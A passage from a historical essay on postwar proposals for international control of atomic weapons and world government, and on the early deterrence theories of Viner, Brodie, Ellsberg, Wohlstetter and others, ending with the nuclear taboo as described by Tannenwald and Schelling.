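Baruch kept the Authority but left more room for private companies in mining and refining. His largest addition was punishment. In the speech reproduced as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he asked for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of anybody who made or held a bomb illegally, seized one of the Authority's plants or obstructed its work. Under the United Nations Charter, the Security Council could punish a state only if none of its five permanent members objected, so a permanent member that cheated could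 veto its own punishment. Baruch therefore wanted no veto in atomic matters.

He was also firmer than the consultants about the order of events. Governments first had to agree on a system of control, put it into effective operation and set the penalties. After that, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its full knowledge.

Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and the Secretary of Commerce, Henry Wallace, all argued that the fight over the veto was pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, the other signatories could go to war with it whatever the Security Council's voting rules were. They were right that a voting rule cannot force a great power to comply. Baruch's plan removed the legal obstacle to punishing a violator but created no force to carry out the punishment. He had also told the public that the veto was the central issue,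 which made it hard for him to compromise on it.

Wallace's complaint about the timetable was more serious. He said the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that the plan required it to reveal both before the Americans decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe count the early survey of Soviet resources among Baruch's changes. But the consultants had already put raw materials first in the timetable, and Goldschmidt points out that their plan would have brought foreign staff into the Soviet Union long before the Americans gave up a weapon. Baruch made the terms harsher, but the consultants' plan already contained what Stalin was least likely to accept.

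### What the Soviet Union proposed instead

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June. He proposed a treaty that banned making or using atomic weapons and required states to destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each state would have six months to pass laws against violations and would punish its own offenders. The Security Council veto would stay. Gromyko did not then offer international inspection, so the United States would have disarmed on trust. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, replied by listing earlier bans that had failed, including one on poisoning wells, according to *Soviet's Proposal*, a 1946 newspaper report in Papers Past.

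A year later, on 11 June 1947, Gromyko went further and proposed an International Control Commission that would periodically inspect mines and plants in every country and could investigate further if it suspected a violation. States would still own all the mines and plants, and the ban on weapons would have to be in force before the inspection treaty was concluded.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal, March 1946 | Baruch, June 1946 | Gromyko, June 1946 | Gromyko, June 1947 |
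|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the dangerous work? | The Authority | The Authority, with more room for private mining | States | States |
| International inspection | Mainly of raw materials | Yes, with free access | None | Periodic, and on suspicion |
| Who punishes a violator? | Left open; other states would have time to rearm | The signatories, without a veto | The violator's own courts | The Security Council, with a veto |
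| When do the American bombs go? | Left to negotiation | After control works | Within three months | Before inspection begins |

### The vote and the long end

During the autumn of 1946 the Commission's experts agreed that control was technically feasible, but the political disagreement continued. On 29 October the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, attacked the Baruch Plan at the General Assembly as a device for keeping the American monopoly.

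On 30 December 1946 the Commission voted ten to none for a report built on the American principles, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Commission could only advise the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet delegate had taken no part in discussing the draft, and the Polish delegate had argued that no report was worth making until the permanent members agreed on principles. The drafting committee had failed to agree on the clause removing the veto and had sent it forward unresolved.

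Baruch resigned soon afterwards. On Christmas Eve, six days before the vote, Soviet scientists had started their first reactor. After Congress passed a law ending Britain's wartime collaboration with the Americans, Britain secretly decided in January 1947 to build a bomb. According to OSTI's *international control*, part of the US Department of Energy's history of the Manhattan Project, the Baruch Plan was a dead letter by early 1947.

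The Commission kept meeting anyway. Western diplomats spent much of 1947 working out the details of the Authority. They held many sessions on whether it should own uranium still in the ground, and decided that it should not. On 5 April 1948 the majority rejected the Soviet proposals of June 1947 by 9 votes to 2. On 17 May, after more than 200 meetings, the Commission reported that it had reached an impasse. The General Assembly continued the debate until 11 January 1952. On that day it created a new Disarmament Commission, according to an Eisenhower Library chronology hosted by ICAAD, a human-rights group.

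### Was agreement ever possible?

Zaidi and Dafoe judge that failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They doubt that cleverer or better-informed diplomacy would have changed the result.

They treat the trade-off between openness and safety as the most basic obstacle. Inspections thorough enough to satisfy the Americans would also have revealed targets for their bombs. The Soviet Union had no bomb in 1946 and relied partly on keeping its factories' locations secret for its defence. A gradual handover had a similar problem, since each stage would leave one side exposed while it waited for the other.

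They also find that neither government much wanted an agreement. With American troops going home, Washington relied on the bomb to hold back the Soviet army in Europe, and by the middle of 1946 it was negotiating mainly for propaganda. Many officials did not fear an arms race because they expected to win it. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1948 that comparing Soviet with American industry was "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation". Groves also held that America could give up the bomb only once somebody had enforceably outlawed war. Einstein and Russell had argued for world government from much the same premise, but Groves did not expect war to be outlawed and so argued for keeping the bomb.

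The evidence about Stalin is thinner, as Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge, but most of it points the same way. In August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. The historian David Holloway examined Stalin's cables to Molotov for the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. They show that Molotov proposed adding inspection to the Soviet position in November 1946 because the Americans were exploiting its absence. Stalin approved within two days, remarking that inspection of atomic energy, unlike inspection of other arms, would have to be permanent. This suggests that he had thought about the substance at least a little. Holloway doubts that either Stalin or Molotov considered an agreement possible or desirable. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his.

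Goldschmidt, who came to regret helping to reject the Soviet plan of June 1947, makes the best case on the other side. When the plan arrived, he wrote to colleagues in Paris that the chance of a general agreement had risen from one in ten thousand to perhaps one in fifty, and that the plan deserved serious study. It got very few meetings. He then helped to write the joint statement in which Canadian, Chinese, French and British experts dismissed it. They called it "completely unrealistic" to expect any nation to renounce atomic weapons without an assurance that all others would be prevented from making them. By 1986, 127 countries without nuclear weapons had renounced them without that assurance by joining the later Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Soviet plan would also have opened uranium mines to inspection, which the treaty did not. Goldschmidt concluded that he and his colleagues, full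 of the philosophy of world government, had let "the better" be "the enemy of the good".

He did not think they could have abolished the bomb. He doubted that even a willing West could have finished a treaty before the first Soviet test, and he conceded that Moscow may have made the offer because it knew the West would refuse. He thought they might have missed a smaller chance, in which two nuclear powers with a limited number of bombs each agreed, before the hydrogen bomb, to keep any other country from getting nuclear weapons. Later they might have dismantled arsenals that were still small enough to count. Zaidi and Dafoe could accept most of this, since they mainly rule out the full scheme.

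Their word "overdetermined" claims a little too much. It implies that several independent causes were each enough to prevent agreement, so removing one would have changed nothing. But they describe the causes as connected, with the strategic obstacles producing much of the confusion and reluctance, so one change might have removed several at once. They mention a historian's speculation that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. They also suggest that two powers of equal strength could have found a fair bargain more easily. A better negotiator in New York could not have brought about either change. Full international control looks very unlikely in the circumstances of 1946, but not impossible if the late 1940s had gone differently.

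### World government outside the negotiations

The federalists wanted much more than the diplomats were discussing, and no government backed them. Their most detailed design was the constitution that Robert Hutchins's committee published in Chicago in March 1948. Voters across the world would elect a convention with one delegate for every million people. The convention would choose a 99-member legislature and a president, who would serve a single six-year term. A Chamber of Guardians, chaired by the president and separate from the legislature, would control the armed forces. The draft also gave the world republic powers to tax and regulate trade, and declared earth, water, air and energy the common property of mankind.

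Based on populations at the time, the United States would have had about 6% of the delegates to that convention, and China and India together more than a third. The United States had the only atomic bombs and about half the world's industrial production. It is hard to see how any American politician could have recommended exchanging that advantage for such a small share of the delegates.

The resolutions in Congress proposed far less. They named world federation as a goal without saying what powers it should have or when it should begin, and they would have bound nobody. The same was true of most state resolutions, though a few states, including California, asked for a constitutional convention so that the United States could join a world federal government. Support on this scale shows that the idea was respectable, but not that the sponsors would have voted to give up the army.

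The resolution also came at a bad time. Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September 1949, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee opened its hearings on the resolution in October. A Senate subcommittee followed in February 1950, the same month that *Newsweek* reported that members of Congress were starting to speculate about preventive war. Neither house adopted the resolution. The federalists had always said that the American nuclear monopoly would end, and the Soviet test proved them right on that point, but it also removed the main thing the United States could offer in return for a Soviet signature.

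The Korean War began in June 1950. The Security Council could authorise force only because the Soviet delegate was boycotting it, and the troops who fought under the United Nations flag were mostly American and South Korean. A common government with Moscow now seemed absurd to many Americans and treasonable to some. Veterans' and patriotic societies attacked the federalists as subversive, and several state legislatures withdrew the resolutions they had passed a year or two earlier. Gallup repeated its question in 1955 and found that public support had fallen too.

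### What nobody tried

No state ever handed a uranium mine, reactor or bomb to an international owner. The Commission never produced a charter ready for signature. No country put its army under a world authority, and no great power offered to. Because these remedies were never tried, the events of 1946 to 1950 provide good evidence about whether they were obtainable but almost none about whether they would have worked.

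People can still judge parts of the designs on their merits. Denaturing would have failed. The estimate of a year's warning after a seizure dated from when the only bomb factories in the world were American, and Baruch told the Commission that a government that had prepared in secret might need much less time. In the designs' favor, the stockpile was so small that cheating would have been hard to hide. The United States had fewer than twenty bombs in 1947, and Goldschmidt thought it could not have kept back a significant number even if it had wanted to. By 1986 the superpowers had tens of thousands, and he believed nobody could ever again check a declaration that they were all gone.

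Goldschmidt also did not think either plan would have held in a great war. As long as major sovereign states could wage all-out war on one another, he wrote, no system of control would stop a state from using nuclear weapons if it believed its existence depended on them. Russell had told the House of Lords much the same in 1945. Goldschmidt still expected complete security only in a distant future when the world was "open and united under a single government".

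## What other conclusions did people draw from the bomb at the time?

Many well-informed people accepted what the physicists said about the bomb but did not conclude that humanity needed world government to survive. Within three months of Hiroshima, some of them had described roughly what later happened, with hostile states acquiring atomic bombs but not using them on one another. They disagreed about whether to welcome this outcome.

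### Retaliation as a reason not to attack

Einstein had called war inevitable as long as powerful nations stayed sovereign, but Jacob Viner, an economist at the University of Chicago, thought the bomb might prevent a great war by making it pointless to start one. At a conference in September 1945, he called the bomb the cheapest way yet devised to kill human beings and predicted that it would be "peacemaking in effect". He gave his reasons that November in a lecture to the American Philosophical Society, *The Implications of the Atomic Bomb for International Relations* (reprinted 2024).

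Viner agreed with the physicists that secrecy would fail and that no defence was in sight. He also granted that striking first would be an advantage. But according to a summary of the lecture on Stanford's website, he did not expect governments to keep their bombs where one attack could destroy them all. If a country spread its bombs out, some would survive, and the attacker would lose its cities too. Viner asked what difference it would make which country lost its cities at nine in the morning and which at noon.

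Franck's group had rejected deterrence because they thought a surprise attack might cripple the victim. Viner answered that the victim could prepare for such an attack. Strategists later called the result second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack.

Viner thought world government unlikely in the near future, because two states dominated the world and neither would give up its vital interests for it. He hoped instead for patient diplomacy among the great powers, supported by the United Nations. The UN's economic and social work might gradually give people some sense of belonging to one community.

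Bernard Brodie, a former doctoral student of Viner's, was known for his books on naval strategy. At first he was unsure whether the bomb would deter wars or provoke them. By 1946, when he published *The Absolute Weapon* with Arnold Wolfers and three other members of Yale's Institute of International Studies, he had come to share Viner's view that it would deter them.

In his chapter *Implications for Military Policy* (Brodie, 1946), Brodie argued that the bomb was "a weapon for aggressors", as Oppenheimer had called it, only if the aggressor did not have to fear retaliation. An aggressor that did would gain little by destroying the enemy's cities a few hours or days before losing its own. It could evacuate its people as it attacked, but it could not move its factories. Brodie thought no victory would be worth the destruction, which even for the winner would be far worse than what Germany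 had just suffered.

Brodie thought a good chance of retaliation was enough to deter an attack, or even a belief that there was a good chance. "The prediction is more important than the fact," he wrote. If a government thinks losing its cities would be twenty times as bad as winning the war would be good, any chance of retaliation above one in twenty makes the attack a bad bet.

Others worried that a country might not know who had attacked it. Brodie found this "almost too preposterous to be worth answering". He argued that countries do not attack without warning and that, with only two or three great powers left, everybody would know who the enemy was. He was also less worried than Franck's group about agents hiding bombs in American cities, except in ports that foreign ships could easily reach.

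He complained that advocates of world government argued on an "or else" basis that left no room to ask whether their plan was feasible. In principle he did not mind whether national or international forces guaranteed retaliation. But the United States could protect its striking power by itself, while any scheme of world order needed the agreement of America's rivals.

Brodie also saw a danger in international control. If every country gave up the bomb and one secretly kept or rebuilt it, it would have a hidden monopoly and could attack without fear. He considered this one of the most disastrous situations imaginable, and wanted any control system to be practically 100% effective. So a control scheme that worked fairly well might be worse than none. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had thought nobody could hide an operation large enough to matter.

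Brodie thought war was still possible after the bomb. He wrote that the horrors of modern war "should have been a sufficient deterrent" but had not been. He blamed the last war on reckless dictators who, like their generals, thought they could wage aggressive war at little loss to themselves. He thought such men might come to power again, but that the bomb could at least rid the generals of that belief. In another passage, quoted by the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2012), he warned that the bomb might deter direct attacks on great powers "without preventing the political crises out of which wars generally develop".

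Brodie's forecast also depended on preparations that nobody had made. The president, his successors and the senior commanders were all based in Washington. A single bomb there might not kill everyone who could take charge, but it could throw the country's resistance into complete confusion. In 1946 Brodie saw no public evidence that the American military had begun to think in these terms.

### Orwell expected a stalemate and dreaded it

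George Orwell published "You and the Atom Bomb" in *Tribune*, a London weekly, on 19 October 1945. He argued that cheap weapons such as the rifle had given ordinary people a chance against their rulers, while expensive ones strengthened large states. Because the bomb was very expensive, only three or four states would have it. He thought they might tacitly agree never to use it on one another and to threaten only people who could not retaliate. This would end large wars but indefinitely prolong a "peace that is no peace", a condition he called a "cold war".

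He returned to the subject in "Toward European Unity" (1947), part of the *Future of Socialism* series in the American magazine *Partisan Review*. He saw three possibilities. The Americans might attack while only they had the bomb. Several countries might acquire it and then fight, which would wreck industrial civilisation. Or everybody might be too frightened to use it, which he called "the worst possibility of all". Two or three huge states, unable to conquer one another and safe from revolt, would then keep their people in slavery with a permanent phoney war. He wrote that such civilisations "might remain static for thousands of years". The only escape he could imagine was to make democratic socialism work across western Europe.

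Russell was considering almost the same question in these years, but his list of possible outcomes does not include Orwell's third one. Orwell was right that fear might hold for decades among a few heavily armed powers, but wrong about what life inside them would be like. The Soviet Union, which came closest to his description, broke up in 1991 after 69 years.

Orwell's argument is still awkward for anyone who treats survival as the only thing at stake. Einstein and Russell compared world government with destruction, but Orwell thought a certain kind of peace might be worse than destruction, and a world government could have produced that peace just as easily as a stalemate could.

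### A government needs a community to govern

Reinhold Niebuhr, an American Protestant theologian who wrote often about politics, shared the physicists' alarm. In *The Atomic Issue* (October 1945), he expected other countries to repeat the American work within eighteen months to three years. But he did not think anyone could soon ban the bomb or abolish war.

He gave several reasons why a ban would fail:

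- The great powers had managed to outlaw only one weapon, poison gas, and he put that down to gas being of little use in modern war.
- Inspectors would have to examine every physics laboratory and mine and almost every kind of factory. That would increase distrust, and a report of cheating might itself start a war.
- Countries that had never learned how to make a bomb could not be on equal terms with those that had.
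- A ban would keep the bomb out of the first days of a great war at most.

World government would have met the last of these objections by abolishing war, but Niebuhr thought the world was too divided for it. He argued that ten powers of roughly equal strength would be easier to bring under one authority than two giants, and that "no purely constitutional artifact" could hold those two. He preferred to reduce mistrust, perhaps by sharing the secret of the bomb and setting up international laboratories. He admitted that no American government would dare propose this while relations with Russia were so bad, and observed that people respond more to present quarrels than to ultimate dangers, however great.

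Niebuhr argued in "The Illusion of World Government", published in *Foreign Affairs* in 1949, that people who already trust one another and share some habits and loyalties can set up a government, but a government cannot create that trust by decree. He added that communities had often united against a common enemy, but never because their members feared each other. This counts against Einstein's hope that the bomb might frighten the human race into order, because the Americans and the Russians were supposed to unite out of fear of each other.

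World federalists usually replied that thirteen American states had united in 1787. James Burnham, a New York philosophy professor and former Trotskyist, examined this precedent in *The Struggle for the World* (1947). The colonies mostly shared a language and English institutions, had just fought a war together, and feared that the European powers would play them off against each other. Even so, the Philadelphia Convention had to exceed its instructions, New York City threatened to leave its own state, and it took a civil war to settle the matter. The Greek city-states had a common culture and faced conquest by Macedonia and then Rome, but they never united. Burnham noted that the world as a whole could have no outside enemy until there were wars between planets.

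Hans Morgenthau, who taught international relations at Chicago, agreed with both sides of this dispute. In *Politics Among Nations* (1948) he called the case for a world state unanswerable, since there could be no permanent peace without one, but he argued that nobody could set one up under existing conditions. A world state would need people everywhere to accept its authority, support it and obey it even when it ruled against their own nation, and he saw no sign that they would. He thought a world community would have to exist before a world state could, just as the American people had been a community before they had a state. Until then he relied on diplomacy, which could settle or soften particular conflicts and perhaps help a world community develop.

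Morgenthau is the only one of these critics who fully accepted the necessity claim. His position is consistent, because humanity may be unable to get what it needs. But it leaves open how long humanity can wait, and if humanity can wait centuries, his view differs from Viner's mainly in tone.

### Moscow's answer to Einstein

Four Soviet scientists, Sergei Vavilov (the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences), Alexander Frumkin, Abram Ioffe and Nikolai Semyonov, answered Einstein in an open letter in the Moscow weekly *New Times* in November 1947. They praised him as a scientist and an opponent of fascism, but called world government a cover for the world supremacy of capitalist monopolies. They wrote that the Soviet people had fought hard for their independence and that Einstein was asking them to give it up. His suggestion that other countries should start a world government without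 the Soviet Union made them even more suspicious.

Einstein's reply appeared with their letter in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in February 1948. He was conciliatory about Soviet distrust, given what foreign powers had done to the country, and he shared much of their criticism of capitalism. But he denied that capitalism caused every evil or that socialism would cure them all. He found it odd that people who so disliked anarchy in the economy defended it in international politics, in the form of unlimited sovereignty. He wrote that avoiding general destruction had to come before any other aim.

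Einstein had the stronger argument about the causes of war, because states had fought one another long before capitalism. But his correspondents had a good practical point. A world authority in 1948 would have had a non-communist majority, and he could not assure them that it would not use its army against the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists could hardly have published a different view under Stalin, so the letter is better evidence of the government's position than of their own. The government's position mattered more because the government would decide whether the Soviet Union joined.

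### Unity imposed by American power

Burnham accepted nearly everything in the physicists' argument and was more frightened than most of them. He thought two atomic wars would finish Western civilisation, while the village cultures of China, India and Africa would survive almost undamaged. He believed the Third World War had already begun in April 1944, when Greek sailors mutinied in Alexandria, and that any remedy therefore had to work within ten years.

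Burnham called an absolute monopoly of atomic weapons "a necessary (though by no means sufficient) condition" for solving the problem. He compared two centres of atomic power to "a grenade with the pin already pulled". Each side's leader would know that the other side could destroy his country at any moment, and that the other side knew it faced the same danger. Neither leader could rely on the other's goodwill, so each would conclude that he had better strike first. Burnham dismissed the "foolish commentators" who expected fear of retaliation to prevent this, arguing that most modern wars had been attempts to remove a fear.

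Burnham and Brodie were describing the same two leaders, and they disagreed mainly about how much a first strike would achieve. If striking first would cut a country's losses to a tenth of what they would be if the enemy struck first, a leader who sees more than a 10% chance of an enemy attack does better to strike first. If it would cut them only to nine-tenths, the leader would have to be more than 90% sure of an attack. Burnham's argument works only if a first strike disarms the enemy, but he let his imaginary leader admit that "we must expect severe retaliation", and added only that with luck the country could sustain it.

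Burnham concluded that the world would not unite voluntarily in time, so one power would have to unite it, at least partly by force. He thought only the United States and the Soviet Union could do this. He called the result a World Empire, in which the leading nation would hold more than an equal share of power. The empire's only essential job would be to keep the atomic monopoly, so it could leave its members fairly free in other matters. He told believers in world government that an empire was the only way to get one, and that if they were serious, they had already accepted empire in practice.

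Russell had reached a similar position two years earlier. In October 1945, in an article quoted by Trainer, he wrote that an American conquest of the world, followed by government by force, would be better than leaving several great powers independent. Survival was evidently not yet his highest aim, since he also said that month that he would prefer an atomic war, with all its chaos and destruction, to world rule by a government as evil as the Nazis. But by the early 1960s he was arguing against Americans who preferred a world without human beings to a communist one.

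In a letter of May 1948, Russell wrote that after Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan, he had wanted the countries that favoured international control to form an alliance and threaten Russia with war unless it joined and allowed inspection. He thought the threat would probably work. If it did not, he expected the Russians to overrun western Europe and do damage that no reconquest could repair, but he still thought the war would be worth fighting. In the 1950s he denied ever having supported a preventive war, but in a 1959 BBC interview he acknowledged that he had and said he did not repent of it. Trainer recounts that after the Soviet Union had the bomb, Russell gave up the idea of imposing world government by force and put his hopes in a stronger United Nations.

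Neither man's conclusion follows from the physicists' premises alone. Both also had to believe that coercion would work and would do less harm than waiting. But to someone who believes that civilisation is certain to perish without a single authority, even a very destructive war to create one can seem worth fighting. Einstein held much the same belief, but he wanted to invite the Russians to write the first draft of the constitution. The belief could also lead people to reject more modest agreements, as Goldschmidt later thought had happened to the Soviet inspection plan of 1947.

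### Where each of them left the argument

The table compares these positions with the physicists' premises about the end of the monopoly, the lack of a defence, the inevitability of war, the bomb's use in war, the resulting destruction and the need for an authority above states.

| Author | What they kept | What they rejected or changed | What they recommended or expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viner, 1945 | The monopoly will end and no defence will come | Armed states need not fight if both expect to lose their cities; no world authority is needed for that | Dispersed forces, diplomacy and the United Nations |
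| Brodie, 1946 | The same, and a great atomic war would ruin even the winner | The same, provided that retaliation is likely enough | A retaliatory force that can survive an attack |
| Orwell, 1945 and 1947 | An atomic war could wreck civilisation | The great powers may never use the bomb on each other | A long stalemate between tyrannies, unless socialism succeeds in Europe |
| Niebuhr, 1945 and 1949 | A great war would become atomic, whatever states had promised | World government is out of reach, so people must look for safety elsewhere | Reducing mistrust between Russia and the West |
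| Morgenthau, 1948 | Permanent peace requires a world state | Nothing in the premises, only the hope of acting on them soon | Diplomacy, to gain time and prepare a community |
| Soviet scientists, 1947 | The danger of another war | Sovereignty is not the cause, and world government would serve American capitalism | Cooperation between independent states |
| Burnham, 1947 | All six premises | The authority need not rest on consent | An American empire with an atomic monopoly |
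| Russell, 1945–48 | All six premises | The same | World government by agreement, or failing that by threat or war |

### Could a careful reader have known whom to believe?

A reader in 1946 could have predicted that countries would not voluntarily form a world government. Viner, an economist, and Niebuhr, a theologian, both reached this conclusion for reasons anyone could check. Two powers dominated the world, they distrusted each other, and neither would give up its army. The next two years of negotiations in New York provided more evidence of the same kind.

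Whether the world could survive without a world government was much harder to judge. No two countries had ever faced each other with atomic bombs, and no country had the kind of force that Viner and Brodie were relying on. The precedents conflicted. The armies of the Second World War had left their poison gas in storage, but if Niebuhr was right that gas was not much use, that was little evidence of how countries would treat a weapon that could win a war. Intense fear of bombing in the 1930s had not prevented the war. A small arsenal at a few air bases also fit Burnham's assumptions much better than Brodie's.

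The writers' other predictions would not have shown readers at the time whom to trust either. Viner thought the bomb would strengthen small states, and that "the small country will again be more than a cipher" if it could build one. In fact, most of the countries that built bombs were large or already powerful. Brodie placed rockets with a range of thousands of miles "very much in the future", but the Soviet Union tested one eleven years later. Arms Control Wonk's *Brodie at the Beginning* (2014) concedes that he got some things wrong and still finds that "nobody was more prescient about the nuclear future". That is probably fair, but it was written with hindsight. Burnham was just as intelligent and argued just as carefully, and a reader in 1947 might well have found him more convincing.

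A reader at the time could have noticed, however, that Viner and Brodie had much less to prove. They had to show only that fear of retaliation might prevent an atomic war, while anyone who said that humanity could survive only under world government had to show that deterrence was bound to fail. In 1946 the best argument for that was Franck's point about surprise attack, which Viner had already answered in print. On the evidence available, it was reasonable to think that a good world government would make survival more likely, and to fear that deterrence would break down, but not to be sure that it would. This objection was weaker against Morgenthau's version, which concerned permanent peace, because neither Viner nor Brodie had promised that deterrence would last for ever.

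## What prevented nuclear war in the absence of a world government?

Fear of retaliation is the strongest explanation for why the United States and the Soviet Union did not attack each other. It does not explain why both accepted stalemate or defeat in wars against countries without nuclear weapons rather than use their own. Scholars have added other explanations: a moral rule against using the bomb, treaties that kept most countries from building it, the division of the world between two great powers, and a decline in major wars that may have begun before 1945.

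### How assured retaliation changes the choice

Viner and Brodie had argued in 1945 and 1946 that nobody would gain from starting an atomic war if enough of the victim's bombs survived. Daniel Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, put the argument into a few symbols. Ellsberg was an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force. He imagined a government that can either strike or wait, and that puts the chance of the other side striking first at *q*. Waiting is the better choice when

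(1 − *q*) × (value of no war) + *q* × (value of being struck first) > value of striking first.

The value of *q* at which the two choices are equally good is what Ellsberg called the critical risk:

critical risk = (no war − striking first) ÷ (no war − being struck first).

Suppose two hostile states, A and B, each have a hundred cities, and A measures everything in cities. Peace counts as zero. If B strikes first, A loses 80 cities. Getting rid of B as a rival would be worth 20 cities to A. What A loses by striking first depends on how many of B's weapons survive to hit back. The numbers are invented, but they show how the choice changes:

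| B's nuclear force | Cities A loses if it strikes first | Value to A of striking first | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers on a few airfields | 10 | 20 − 10 = +10 | None; striking is better than peace |
| Bombers spread over many bases | 40 | 20 − 40 = −20 | 20 ÷ 80 = 25% |
| Missiles on submarines | 80 | 20 − 80 = −60 | 60 ÷ 80 = 75% |

If B keeps its bombers on a few airfields, A's best option is to attack, even if it is sure that B is peaceful. Franck's group had feared roughly this in 1945. If B spreads its bombers out, A would rather have peace, but it will still strike if it gets a radar warning that it thinks is 30% likely to be genuine. If B has submarines, A can ignore the same warning.

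B makes the same calculation about A, so each side's fear depends on how safe the other side feels. A country can therefore make itself less safe by buying weapons that are good for attacking but easy to destroy. Ellsberg's example was a proposal to put American medium-range missiles on fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. The missiles would do great damage in an American first strike but almost none after a Soviet one, so he thought they might make a Soviet attack more likely. Submarines and missiles in hardened shelters had the opposite effect.

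### A force that can strike second

Many people in the 1950s thought that deterrence would be automatic once both sides had hydrogen bombs. Albert Wohlstetter, also at RAND, thought they were badly wrong. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), he listed Winston Churchill and the leaders of both American parties among them. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that if the Russians had ten thousand missiles and the Americans had ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers, only a madman would attack. Wohlstetter calculated that even if the Americans kept the bombers in strong shelters at ten separate bases, the chance of any of them surviving the attack was about one in a million.

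He listed six hurdles for a force meant to retaliate. It has to operate safely and affordably for years in peacetime. After an attack it has to survive, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, get through the air defences, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. If four-fifths of the weapons that reached each of the last five hurdles got over it, only about a third would get over all five. In 1956 the average American bomber was in the air only about 4% of the time, often without bombs, although many people believed a third of the fleet was always aloft and ready for combat.

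Wohlstetter concluded that second-strike capability was achievable but would take "sustained intelligent effort", and that the United States might lack that capability at critical moments in the 1960s. The United States then built much of what he asked for. The first submarine with Polaris missiles went on patrol in November 1960, missiles in underground silos followed, and the Soviet Union built similar forces later in the decade.

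The best evidence that fear of retaliation worked is how leaders behaved when war seemed close. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy heard that an American spy plane had strayed over Russia. "There is always some so-and-so who doesn't get the word," he said. Robert Jervis uses the story in his 1988 article *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* to show that Kennedy was less afraid of what the Soviet leader intended than of something going wrong. Jervis also cites a study of American deterrence by Alexander George and Richard Smoke, which found that governments almost never challenged a deterrent threat unless they believed they could calculate and control the risks, and nuclear weapons make that harder to believe.

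But if Wohlstetter was right, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had a secure second-strike force in the 1950s, so such forces cannot explain why they did not fight between 1949 and about 1960. Deterrence may require less than he thought. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin, 2025), a review of research on why nobody has used the bomb since 1945, separates two ideas that other scholars tend to conflate. Some theorists, such as Kenneth Waltz, held that the destruction a nuclear war would cause is enough to deter, even if retaliation is uncertain, while others held that a threat deters only if the enemy believes it.

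The first possible answer, which is close to Brodie's, is that even a small chance of retaliation makes an attack not worth the risk when the possible loss is many times the gain. On this view, the weak forces of the 1950s were enough to deter an attack, because a country with a few vulnerable bombers can pose that risk. The other possible answer is that no one in Moscow wanted to attack in the first place.

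### Where the logic fails

Ellsberg knew that war could still come even if his inequality held. One government might misjudge how the other saw its choices. Circumstances might change quickly. For example, if A is losing a smaller war and now values "peace" at minus 30 cities, it does better to attack a rival whose bombers are only spread out, and its critical risk against a rival with submarines falls from 75% to 60%. Leaders might also act on impulse, or subordinates might act without orders.

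Accidents are the worst gap in the theory, because the threat of retaliation cannot prevent equipment failures. Protecting a force from attack can also make accidents more likely. Wohlstetter noted that scattering weapons gave more people control over them, and that keeping more armed bombers in the air increased the chances of a crash. In 1959 he and Henry Rowen wrote in RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* that such a system must rely on "positive signals", so that a crew would attack only after receiving an explicit order.

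In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), the economist Thomas Schelling said that the United States learned only by 1961, after some fifteen years as a nuclear power, how secure the custody of warheads had to be. Deterrence can explain why no government chose to start a nuclear war, but not why none of the false alarms and accidents of those years started one.

### A rule against using the bomb

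The United States fought to a stalemate in Korea and lost in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan. Britain fought Argentina over the Falkland Islands in 1982. None of their opponents had nuclear weapons, though some had nuclear-armed backers. The nuclear powers had much less reason to fear retaliation in these wars than in a war with each other, but they still did not use the bomb.

In *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999), Nina Tannenwald called the usual explanation, deterrence, "either wrong or incomplete". She argued that a taboo against using nuclear weapons had developed since 1945, and described it to the Buddhist magazine SGI Quarterly as a "normative prohibition". She also allowed that luck had played some part. Her 2007 book of the same title examines four occasions when American leaders considered using the bomb: Japan in 1945, Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War. Many of President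 Eisenhower's officials thought atomic weapons could stop the Chinese army in Korea. According to Goddard and Larkin's summary of her account, Eisenhower held back because he worried about reactions at home and abroad.

Schelling's lecture gives the best short history of this change. He began with the novelist C. P. Snow, who wrote in 1960 that nuclear war within ten years was a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers cut their arsenals drastically. Schelling recalled that nobody seemed to find this extravagant.

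In February 1953 Eisenhower's Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, told the National Security Council that the distinction between atomic and other weapons was false and that the government should break it down. "Somehow or other we must manage to remove the taboo," he said that October. In 1955 Eisenhower told reporters that he saw no reason not to use atomic weapons on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet". In September 1964 President Johnson took the opposite view, saying that "there is no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon" and that no nation had used a nuclear weapon for "19 peril-filled years".

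Schelling was struck by those nineteen years of non-use. Johnson was treating them as valuable in themselves, something a president would destroy by using even one small bomb. Every further year made the decision to use one harder. The rule against using nuclear weapons is a sharp line, and Schelling compared it to the rule that a recovering alcoholic must not have "one little drink". By the late 1950s engineers could make a nuclear weapon less powerful than the largest ordinary bombs, but people still treated it as a different kind of weapon. In the 1970s somebody proposed generating clean electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns. Schelling saw American arms controllers and energy analysts unanimously dismiss the idea without arguing against it.

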